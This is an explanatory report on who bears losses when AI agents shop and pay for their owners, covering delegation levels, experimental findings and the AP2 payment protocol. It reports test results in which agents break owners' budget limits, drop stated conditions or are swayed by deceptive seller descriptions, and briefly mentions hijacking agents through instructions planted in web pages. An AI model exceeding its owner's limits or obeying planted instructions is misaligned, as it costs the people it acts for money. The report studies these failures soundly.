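# Who bears the losses when AI agents buy and sell for their owners

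## The parties to an agent purchase and the ways money is lost

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out steps for someone. Some agents now shop, which involves searching for a product, comparing offers, sometimes negotiating, and paying. Payment companies call this agentic commerce. An agent's owner is the person or business it acts for, called the principal in agency law (the law on acting for others).

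An agent purchase can involve six or more parties besides the buyer, from the company that runs the agent to the seller's bank. When the purchase goes wrong, who bears the loss depends on contract law, payment law and the private rules of card networks, most of which are older than AI agents. The outcome affects other buyers too, because a company that pays for its agent's mistakes has a reason to build an agent that makes fewer.

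A simple hypothetical case illustrates most of the difficulty. A traveller asks her AI agent for a refundable flight under $600. The airline's AI agent offers a non-refundable fare at $560, and her agent accepts and pays. Some weeks later she has to cancel the trip and loses the $560.

The example assumes that the traveller's money is "gone" because her fare gives no credit and she cancels after any initial cancellation window has closed. Airlines often give something back on a non-refundable ticket. According to the consumer guide *United Airlines*, United generally gives a flight credit for a cancelled non-refundable ticket, and a partial credit even for Basic Economy, its most restrictive fare. A Basic Economy buyer can also cancel within 24 hours of booking if departure is at least a week away.

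### Who takes part

The traveller deals with an agent provider, the company that offers and runs her agent. The model developer is the company that trained the agent's underlying AI model. OpenAI is both for its own agents. A smaller shopping service may rent its model from a developer the traveller has no dealings with.

The merchant of record, on the other side, is the seller that takes the payment in its own name and answers for refunds and disputes. Here that is the airline, though it could have been a travel agency if she had booked through one. The airline's agent also has a provider and a model developer, and the same developer's model can run on both sides.

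The remaining parties move the money. The issuer is the traveller's card bank and the acquirer is the airline's. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the two banks and sets the rules that both follow. A typical purchase then runs like this:

1. The traveller tells her agent what she wants: refundable, under $600. The provider's software passes this to the model, which turns it into searches and messages.
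2. Her agent and the airline's agent exchange offers until her agent accepts one.
3. Her agent presents a means of payment at the airline's checkout. This may be her card number or a payment token, a substitute number that can work for only one agent, merchant or amount.
4. The airline sends a payment request to its acquirer, which forwards it through the network to the issuer. The issuer approves or declines.
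5. The issuer pays the acquirer through the network, the acquirer credits the airline (less fees), and the issuer bills the traveller.

The instruction and the money take different routes. The traveller's request for a refundable ticket goes to the agent provider and the model, and perhaps on to the airline's agent. Her $560 goes from the issuer to the acquirer to the airline. The banks, which can reverse a payment, may never learn what she requested. The agent provider knows what she wanted but has never held her money.

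Some services route the payment through the agent provider. Visa's *The rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes a model in which the AI platform takes the owner's money and then pays the merchant in a second transaction, and gives a shopping feature from the AI search company Perplexity as an early example. An owner who wants her money back can at least start with the platform that took it.

### How much the owner hands over

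In the same paper, Visa set out four stages of delegation. In the first, the AI only recommends purchases. In the second, it starts a checkout that the owner must confirm. In the third, it completes low-risk purchases by itself within narrow limits, and in the fourth, it manages complex purchasing with little human input. The last two belong together for the question of who bears a loss, because in both the payment goes through before any person has looked at the purchase. That leaves three degrees of delegation: the agent recommends, the owner approves each purchase, or the owner approves only the instruction.

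The outcome in the flight example differs under each arrangement. If the agent only recommends, the traveller goes to the airline's site, reads or skips the fare conditions, and buys the ticket herself. Any mistake she makes is then an ordinary buyer's mistake, even if bad advice led to it.

If she approves each purchase, her phone shows her a flight and a price of $560, and she confirms. She has a chance to catch the error, but if she misses it, the record that she agreed to this fare is evidence against her. Her chance of catching the error and the strength of that evidence both depend heavily on whether the approval screen showed the refund conditions or put them behind a link.

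If she approved only the instruction, nobody read the fare before the agent paid. The only remaining protection is whatever limits the payment system can enforce, and a $600 cap does not block a $560 payment.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that the market will and should move to this last degree. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button". Payment systems have so far assumed that a person decides to buy at the moment of payment. That assumption no longer holds when the owner approves only the instruction.

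### Where the market stands in late 2026

ChatGPT Wallet, the best-known consumer product, still requires the owner to approve every purchase. OpenAI launched it on 13 November 2026, and *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps. The owner adds a card once, then before each purchase checks the items, the total and the card, and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. That confirmation leaves a record of the purchase the owner permitted. The card network then issues a payment token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details. Merchants keep control of prices, delivery and returns, and owners keep their card's protection for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

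OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, but at launch the Wallet was open only to adult US Pro subscribers with eligible American Express, Mastercard or Visa cards. They use it through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots.

It was also a second attempt. OpenAI's earlier feature, Instant Checkout, let people buy inside the chat and charged merchants 4% of each sale, or $22.40 on a $560 fare. Merchants found this too expensive, Fortune (2026) reported in June. OpenAI shelved the feature and, for now, takes no cut of Wallet purchases.

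OpenAI expects owners to delegate more over time, setting limits on spending, categories or time periods and leaving the rest to the agent (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The Visa partnership provides for this with card tokens that are each tied to one agent and carry spending caps, approval thresholds and merchant restrictions (The Next Web, *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*). Visa expects a person to approve most purchases at first.

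Other companies already let owners approve limits instead of each purchase. An owner can set PayBox, a wallet from the payments company MoonPay, to restrict an agent to purchases under $100 or to notify the owner before each one. Business purchases may also work this way. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) notes that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy computing services by themselves within limits a user sets.

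Visa (2026) announced on 2 July that agents had made live purchases in Europe from independent merchants, including the travel seller lastminute.com and the retailer Frasers. More than 30 card issuers took part, including Barclays, ING and Revolut. The cardholders authenticated with passkeys, which are cryptographic logins stored on a device. The purchases could fit either of the two higher degrees of delegation, because Visa refers both to explicit authorisation by the consumer and to agents acting within "consumer-defined parameters", and does not say whether each cardholder saw the final basket. Visa named the banks and some of the merchants, which makes the announcement good evidence that the system works, but it gave no number or value for the purchases that would show how much people use it.

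Consumers use general-purpose agents, such as OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse, for jobs that range from product research to buying, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Several large companies block these agents. United Airlines announced in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) that it would bar unauthorised personal agents from its own platforms and from bookings through travel agencies and aggregators, for reasons that included unintended purchases and exposed passwords. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its site, and the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan also block them. Even a merchant that accepts agents may turn one away by accident, because its fraud filters can mistake the agent for a criminal. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes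 this problem.

Agentic commerce is still "only a tiny percentage" of online commerce, though it is growing fast, according to Fortune's July article on PayBox (Fortune, 2026). The flight example is therefore somewhat ahead of common practice. United would try to block the traveller's agent, and ChatGPT Wallet would need her approval before paying.

### Five kinds of loss

Theft is the most familiar way money is lost. A criminal may steal the owner's card details or passwords, or take over the agent itself, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reports that Norman Menz, chief executive of the security company Flare, predicted on a panel that criminals would hijack agents and also run new ones on stolen identities. Bank of America has told its customers never to share user IDs and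 passwords with an agent, according to Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*. Payment tokens reduce part of this risk by letting the agent pay without having the card number, so it cannot leak it. They help less once someone has hijacked the agent, which can then spend whatever the token and the owner's limits permit.

A second kind of loss occurs when an agent breaks a limit its owner stated, as the traveller's agent would have done by paying $640. Software outside the agent can block many such payments, because every payment request includes an amount and identifies a merchant, and the issuer or the network can compare both with the owner's limits. Conditions on the product are harder to enforce. For example, whether a ticket is refundable depends on the airline's fare rules, and somebody has to read those rules and pass on the result.

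Money can also be lost on an authorised but unwanted purchase, where the agent had the power to buy and the merchant delivered, but the result did not match what the owner meant. Wagman imagines an agent booking a family holiday on a budget of $5,000. It chooses non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. A check for fraud or non-delivery finds no problem, because the payments are in order and the merchants supplied what the agent ordered.

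An owner can also lose by getting a worse bargain than a better agent would have struck. In Wagman's story, the agent accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Or suppose the traveller gets her refundable ticket for $590, when a more capable agent would have bargained the airline down to $540. She has lost $50 and will probably never know it. Payment records don't show this loss, because measuring it requires a guess about a deal that never happened. Even a capable agent may get its owner a worse bargain if its provider earns fees or advertising money from merchants, because the provider then has a reason to steer owners towards those merchants. The owner cannot easily see that happening.

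The last kind of loss starts with an error on the seller's side. The airline's agent might label a non-refundable fare as refundable, and the traveller's agent would read the label correctly and buy the fare. Such errors can also cost the merchant money. If the airline's agent offers a $560 seat for $56, the airline must either honour the price or dispute it.

How to classify the $560 ticket depends on what happened. If the limits the traveller recorded for the agent (her "mandate" in payment protocols) included "refundable", the purchase broke a stated limit. If they covered only price and destination, and she mentioned refunds in conversation, the ticket looks like an authorised but unwanted purchase. If the airline's agent misdescribed the fare, the error started there. A lawyer or a bank would need to know which of these happened before deciding anything, but couldn't tell from the traveller's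 card statement, which shows the same airline and the same $560 in every case.

The size of the loss also depends on whether the traveller cancels. Suppose the airline also sold a refundable seat for $595. If she flies, her agent's mistake has saved her $35. If she cancels, it has cost her $560. Where *q* is the chance that she cancels, the refundable ticket costs her 595 × (1 − *q*) on average, so the non-refundable one, at $560, is cheaper on average whenever *q* is below about 6%. An agent provider could defend the purchase on those grounds, but the traveller could answer that she had asked for a ticket she could cancel, not for the lowest average cost. Travellers who receive the wrong fare and fly anyway have little reason to complain, so complaints will undercount this sort of error.

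Wagman lists the parties who might bear such a loss: the owner, if the instruction was unclear; the agent provider, if its model misunderstood; the merchant, if its agent pushed through a worse deal; a platform that ranked the offers; or the company that carried out the payment. In her view, no rule decides among them today. Courtney Robinson of the financial data company Akoya made much the same point on the panel that Kahn covered, saying that liability is "wide open" and companies are negotiating it between themselves. Both were speaking of purchases that the owner did not intend. Liability for theft is less open, and another panellist, Ben Leventhal of the restaurant rewards company Blackbird Labs, expected merchants to keep bearing fraud losses, as they do in most online card sales.

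Merchants may also pay for some honest mistakes, whatever their contracts provide. Matt Maher, who runs the research firm M7 Innovations, told the same panel that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from the clothing chain Gap, he would probably complain to Gap and expect his money back.

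## How often agents cost their owners money in tests

Researchers have measured losses like these in experiments where AI agents bargain and shop, and where each purchase can be checked against what the owner asked for. Some losses come from errors: the agent breaks a limit, buys the wrong thing, or passes over a better offer on the same page. Others occur when the agent follows every instruction but pays more than it had to because the other side bargained better. An owner can at least argue for a refund after an error, but no refund rule covers being outbargained, just as none covers a person who haggles badly over a used car.

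### Broken budgets and stalled talks

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over 50 products drawn from a set of 100 cars, electronic devices and homes. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its owner's budget, and had instructions to get the lowest price it could and reject anything over budget. The seller's agent also knew the wholesale price and had instructions never to sell below it. The two exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds, until the buyer accepted or walked away. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself.

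Each product came with five budgets, from 20% above the retail price down to 20% below wholesale. At the lowest budget no price could satisfy both agents' instructions, so the buyer's agent should have walked away. Some agents closed a deal anyway:

| Model | Bought over budget (% of negotiations) | Sold below wholesale (% of negotiations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
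| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

Models went over budget only at the three lowest of the five budget levels, all below the retail price, so the risk fell on owners with less to spend. If each level had the same number of negotiations, the rate at those three levels was five-thirds of the figure in the table, or about 3.6% for GPT-4.1 and 20% for Qwen2.5-7B.

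These rates count breaches regardless of size, so going $1 over budget counts the same as going $1,000 over. They also depend on another model, GPT-4o, which estimated the wholesale prices, extracted the agreed price from each conversation, and judged whether the buyer had accepted. A few misread conversations could account for part of the smallest rates.

When given a generous budget, some agents paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not pay above retail. Agents with larger budgets also won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Part of that gap exists because an agent whose budget is below retail can only buy at a discount.

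Zhu and colleagues counted a negotiation as a deadlock if it reached 30 rounds without a deal or a rejection. Deadlocks were most common among weaker buying models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one. A deadlock wastes computing time and may lose the owner a purchase, but no money leaves her account.

### What a weaker bargainer costs

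Zhu and colleagues measured the price difference between strong and weak agents in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they compared. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself. Compared with that baseline, weaker buying agents paid the same seller 1.1% to 2.1% more, and weaker selling agents got prices 6.9% to 14.1% lower. The profits of the selling agents' owners must have fallen by a larger percentage, since profit is only part of the price. The average price was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect negotiations over homes.

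In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without asking anyone for approval.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In one of the all-Opus runs, the employees actually exchanged the goods their agents had traded, in 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

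Across the 782 deals that agents completed in the four runs, an Opus seller got on average $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid on average $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was $20.05. Anthropic notes that these averages might overstate the effect of using Opus if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

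A buyer's expected loss per purchase is roughly the chance of having the weaker agent multiplied by the extra price that agent pays. In the mixed runs this was 0.5 × $2.45, or about $1.23 on a $20 purchase. A buyer who certainly has the weaker agent expects to lose the full $2.45, about 12% of the price, or $245 over a hundred such purchases.

That 12% doesn't apply everywhere. On the traveller's $560 flight it would be $68, while the range from Zhu and colleagues' test gives only $6 to $12. Much of the difference is probably due to the goods. Both agents in Zhu and colleagues' test could see a retail price, which a broken folding bike doesn't have. An airline fare is closer to the goods in their test than to the bike.

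The employees did not seem to notice the gap. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning an even deal, and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred their Opus agent's results and 11 preferred their Haiku agent's, a split that could easily be chance. The sample is too small to show that owners can't tell the difference. Still, the employees had seen the results of all four runs when they answered, and an ordinary owner never gets that comparison.

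Owners' instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on what buyers paid, or on what sellers received once Anthropic had accounted for the higher asking prices of aggressive sellers.

Stronger models do not always win negotiations, but they almost never agree to contracts that lose money for one side. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for the flagships.

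How the gains were divided depended more on which company had developed the model. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer took an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's flagship was highly capable but was the weakest seller against other companies' flagships, keeping 27% of the gains.

The agents' settings also affected the outcome. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side valued an early deal, and these settings explained 90% of the variation their experimental design produced in who gained. An owner could therefore lose to someone using the same model because her provider had chosen a worse setting.

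Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, also found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller but poorly as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles. The final price depended heavily on the seller's opening price. When each model bargained against itself, the correlation between the two prices was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

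### Regret: the profit an agent leaves unclaimed

When two AI agents bargain, it is hard to say how good a deal was available. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, replaced one of the agents with a fixed program whose hidden limits they knew. This test, called TERMS-Bench, let them calculate the best possible result in each negotiation. In a version with business costs and resale values, they measured each agent's regret, the share of attainable profit that it failed to claim:

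regret = 1 − (total profit earned ÷ total profit attainable)

The totals cover the scenarios in which a profitable deal was possible. Regret is the share of the available profit that an agent fails to earn. Claude Opus 4.6 had a regret of 29% over 192 scenarios, compared with 50% for a simple rule that conceded a fixed fraction at every offer and 80% for GPT-4o-mini. Opus earned $68,592, so the attainable profit was about $97,000 and Opus missed roughly $28,000.

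Regret includes losses from both errors and weak bargaining. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the negotiations, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money. In the main test of 1,800 negotiations per model, Opus 4.6 never agreed to a deal when no price could suit both sides, and it closed 99.3% of the possible deals. But it captured only 69% of the available gain, almost entirely because it settled for worse prices than it could have had.

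An ordinary owner would not know the other side's limit, so she could not prove that shortfall. Whether the provider of a weak agent should pay for such losses anyway is a policy question.

Small shortfalls can also add up. When Zhang and colleagues ran the negotiations one after another and charged operating costs along the way, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions, while the five strongest models never did.

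### Mistakes in choosing what to buy

Most shops have fixed prices, so a shopping agent's main job is to choose. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products on a page. They told agents to stay within a budget or buy a certain colour or brand. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no mistakes.

The agents did worse when one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper. GPT-4o missed a 1% discount more than 25% of the time, and GPT-4.1 missed a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. These mistakes are frequent but cost little, because a 25% chance of missing a 1% discount costs the buyer 0.25% of the price on average, or 25 cents on a $100 purchase.

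Longer tasks produce more serious failures. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a set of 662 shopping tasks, agents had to learn some of the shopper's wishes from a profile or by asking questions. Claude Opus 4.6 found a fully correct product 57.1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did 47.0% of the time. GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements in the shopper's request, but only about 70% of those it had to discover.

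When an agent buys the wrong thing because it never learned what its owner wanted, the owner has often still authorised the purchase. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, and he could not step in before the deal closed.

Agents find it harder to keep to a budget when they have to fill a basket. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) covers 22 agent configurations on 291 shopping tasks with coupons. Only 85% of the results stayed within a spending cap. Most models did much better in Zhu and colleagues' test, where the agent only had to compare one price with one number. When the shopper asked to spend "around" a certain amount, 49% of results fell in the intended range, and agents often spent too little, which frustrates the owner but doesn't cost her any extra money.

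Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did no better at assembling whole baskets. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), they got the basket exactly right in 45% to 54% of 100 tasks. Some of the failures happened because the models were slow and ran out of the conversation turns the test allowed.

### The order of offers and the influence of sellers

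An agent can also choose badly because of the order in which offers arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. Customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1, the model least prone to this, took the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. The owner loses money only if a later offer would have been better, which an agent that stops at the first offer cannot check.

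When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than this result suggests.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents' choices depend on where an option appears on the page, which the owner doesn't control. In the same simulation, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among identical businesses, wherever they appeared in the search results. Allouah and colleagues found strong position effects in tests on their shop page. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as the same product in the bottom row. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant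 difference.

Sellers do control their own descriptions. When Bansal and colleagues tested deceptive descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were vulnerable. In some conditions, nearly all of the vulnerable models' payments went to the dishonest business. Honest sellers can also influence agents' choices. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI model revise a product's description once, the product gained significant market share in a quarter of their experiments. Cherep, Ma and colleagues also found that persuasive wording shifted agents' choices substantially in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025).

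Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much a sales claim sways an agent. They gave agents two matched products, added a sales claim to one, and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials in all, on seven models. One strong claim of popularity offset a price increase of about 13% for GPT-4o, or $17 on a $130 item, and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o also chose the product listed first in 56% of trials.

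Some of the $17 may not be a loss, because the claims were true within the experiment and a sensible person might pay extra for a product that many others had bought. But a buyer who wanted the cheapest adequate headphones has lost money, and she would see nothing wrong with the purchase.

Recent models still lose money to outright fraud. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) put 18 models in charge of simulated businesses, and every one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, spent part of its purchasing budget with fraudulent suppliers. Opus 4.7 lost the smallest share, but the amounts for individual models come from only a handful of orders, so they are a poor guide to which model is safest. Defective goods accounted for 53.4% of the money that went to these suppliers. A buyer who receives defective goods has a clear complaint against the seller, unlike one who got a poor price.

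### What newer models change

Many of these figures describe models that their developers have since replaced, including all nine models in Zhu and colleagues' test, the Claude models in Project Deal, and most of those in the 2025 shopping and marketplace tests. Even Buecheler and colleagues, writing in October 2026, ran their full set of claims on GPT-4o, so their 13% figure is weak evidence of what a new agent would pay.

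Newer models make fewer simple errors. Of the 12 newer models in TERMS-Bench, 11 never agreed to an impossible deal, and the twelfth did so in 0.17% of such cases. The bargaining gap has narrowed much less. The 12 models captured between 52% and 69% of the available gain, so an owner with the wrong model could still lose a lot of money. GPT-5.4 failed the hard shopping tasks in *EComAgentBench* more than half the time.

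Old results still matter where providers use cheap or small models, for example to run an agent on a phone. An update can also change an agent's behavior without making the agent better. Allouah and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row of the page in its preview version and the top row in its official release.

### Why a test rate is not a rate of disputes

Experimenters choose hard cases on purpose. Two of the five budgets in Zhu and colleagues' test were at or below the seller's cost, and few real owners give an agent so little to spend. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval steps and cost checks that companies use with purchasing agents. Checking each contract's profit would have stopped many of the loss-making ones, just as a spending cap on a payment token stops a payment over budget.

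Owners then have to notice the error and decide to complain. Suppose an agent errs on 5% of purchases, safeguards stop half of those errors, owners notice half of the rest, and half of the owners who notice dispute the charge. The dispute rate would be about 0.6%, an eighth of the error rate. These fractions are invented, and the experiments don't provide real ones. Project Deal suggests that very few owners may notice a poor price.

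Most of these tests leave out some causes of real disputes, such as stolen cards, late deliveries and owners who change their minds, so a low error rate in a test doesn't guarantee few disputes.

The tests can also attribute errors to the wrong party. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a test of merchants' websites, opens with an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page gives a nightly rate and mentions a mandatory charge but leaves out tax, so the agent can read the whole page and still not know whether the stay fits the budget. If it books and the bill is too high, a test that counts broken budgets will record an agent error, even though the resort should have provided the missing information.

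## What agent payment protocols record and prove

Payment protocols are shared rules for the messages that companies' software exchanges during a purchase, and they can record some of what a card statement leaves out. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the easiest to follow, because its public specification covers a purchase from the owner's instruction to the receipt. Google published AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

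AP2's records depend on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that software computes from a document using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact document, because changing even one character makes the check fail.

### One purchase, message by message

AP2 splits the owner's approval into two mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment and covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means. Version 0.2 uses the name "checkout mandate", but older descriptions, including a guide from AP2, call it the "cart mandate".

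Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, and a closed mandate covers one specific purchase. An owner who approves each purchase signs the closed mandates herself. An owner who approves only the instruction signs open mandates, and her agent later signs the closed ones.

There are three roles besides the agent and the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the owner's means of payment. A payment processor works for the merchant. The owner gives her approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary fixed code, not an AI model. One company can fill several of these roles.

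AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the order of the messages. If the traveller approves only the instruction, her flight purchase runs like this:

1. She asks for a refundable flight under $600. Her agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, with the limits it has understood her to want.
2. The approval screen shows her both drafts. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
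3. Her agent chooses a flight. The airline returns a checkout, signed with its own key, that lists the fare and the price.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate containing the airline's signed checkout, and a closed payment mandate for $560. It signs both with its own key.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, checks the signatures and compares the payment with her limits. If they match, it releases a payment token. The card network may make the same checks.
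6. The airline receives the token and the checkout mandates. It checks that the checkout is the one it signed and that the purchase meets her limits, then requests payment.
7. The airline's processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this checkout and sends the payment on. The message to her card bank may include a signal that an AI agent took part.
8. The processor signs a payment receipt and the airline signs a checkout receipt. The agent gets both. The credential provider and the network get only the payment receipt.

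The agent may not reuse an open mandate unless a receipt shows that the first attempt failed. Without this rule, it could buy two $560 tickets, each under the $600 limit. The payment companies may also reject duplicates, but AP2 does not require them to.

The closed payment mandate contains the amount, the payee, the means of payment and a transaction number. That number is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the airline's signed checkout. The mandate can also include a payment date, an expiry time and fraud signals from the approval screen. It has no field for the goods, so a bank that holds only the payment mandate can see that $560 went to the airline but cannot work out the fare conditions from the hash. If someone shows the bank a checkout, the bank can confirm that it matches the hash.

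The agent stores the mandates and their receipts, and the credential provider stores the payment receipt. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* requires them to keep the original encoded files, because reformatting a file would change its hash. In a dispute, the checkout mandate can come from the agent or the merchant. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not state how long anyone must keep these files or how a bank can get them, and it leaves dispute resolution to others. It says an automatic way to request the checkout mandate would be very useful, but does not provide one. These gaps could matter to a traveller who cancels weeks after booking.

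The traveller may not hold the key used to sign for her. In one version of AP2, an outside company such as her card issuer gives her a digital credential, and her wallet uses it to sign. In the other, her agent provider shows her the approval screen and signs with its own key. The provider's signature proves that the provider vouched for her consent, which may satisfy an airline that trusts the provider. But it is weak evidence if she and the provider disagree about what the screen showed, because the provider controls both the screen and the key.

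### Which limits would have stopped the flight

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two limits on what an agent may buy: a list of permitted merchants and a list of permitted items. The payment mandate adds others, including limits on the amount, the payee, the date and repeat payments. None of these limits concerns refunds.

| Limit in the traveller's mandate | Would it stop the $560 non-refundable fare? |
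|---|---|
| Maximum payment of $600 | No, because $560 is below it |
| Permitted merchants or payees | Not if she allows this airline |
| Payment date | No, because it only controls when the agent pays |
| Permitted items | Yes, if the list has only refundable fares and each fare type has its own product code |
| A new "refundable" limit | Yes, because an airline that cannot check the limit must reject the mandate |

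The item list works best when the owner already knows what she wants. One of AP2's examples is buying a particular pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. A traveller who wants any suitable refundable flight would need her agent to find the fares and list their codes before she signs. If the agent misread the fare rules, it would put the wrong fare on the list, and she might see only a title such as "Economy Saver" on the approval screen.

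Companies can also add their own limits to AP2. Each needs a unique name, a data format and a rule for checking it. An airline whose software does not recognise a limit must treat it as failed, and can then ask the traveller to approve the final purchase herself. This protects her, but the extra step may lose the airline a sale and gives agent providers a reason to leave out unusual limits.

Somebody would also have to define "refundable". It could mean cash back or travel credit, with or without a fee, up to some deadline. If travel credit counts, a non-refundable United ticket could qualify, because United gives credit when the ticket is cancelled.

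AP2 is inconsistent even about the price limit. It defines the maximum payment in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. Software that follows the definition would store $600 as 60000, and a program that reads that number as dollars would allow a $60,000 purchase. Testing would probably catch this, but version 0.2 of the protocol is still unpolished.

Suppose the traveller told her agent she wanted a refundable ticket, but the agent's draft included only the price and the airline. Every signature is valid and every check passes. The record helps the airline and the agent provider more than it helps her, because it shows a purchase within the limits she approved.

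AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it expects to buy before the owner signs, so she had a chance to notice that "refundable" was missing, although a missing condition is probably harder to spot than a wrong one. When choosing products in *EComAgentBench*, GPT-5.4 sometimes dropped conditions that people had stated outright, and an agent could do the same when drafting a mandate.

Her best evidence is her conversation with the agent. AP2 leaves it out of the mandates, partly for privacy, and does not require the agent provider to save it. Unless she has her own copy, she has to request one from the provider, the company she is blaming.

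The airline's signed checkout is more useful to her if the airline made the mistake. AP2's sample checkout has a field for the return policy, where an airline could record "non-refundable". No standard limit compares that field with what the owner wanted, but the field does show what the airline told her agent. If it said "refundable" and the airline later refused a refund, she would have the airline's signature on the false description.

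### How the other protocols differ

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, identifies the agent to the merchant. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the agent signs its request to the merchant's website and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* lists what the agent sends: whether it intends to browse or buy, whether its owner has an account with the merchant, and optional payment data. The merchant compares the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents. This could stop a fraud filter from flagging the traveller's agent as fraudulent, but the airline would not learn from it that she wanted a refundable fare.

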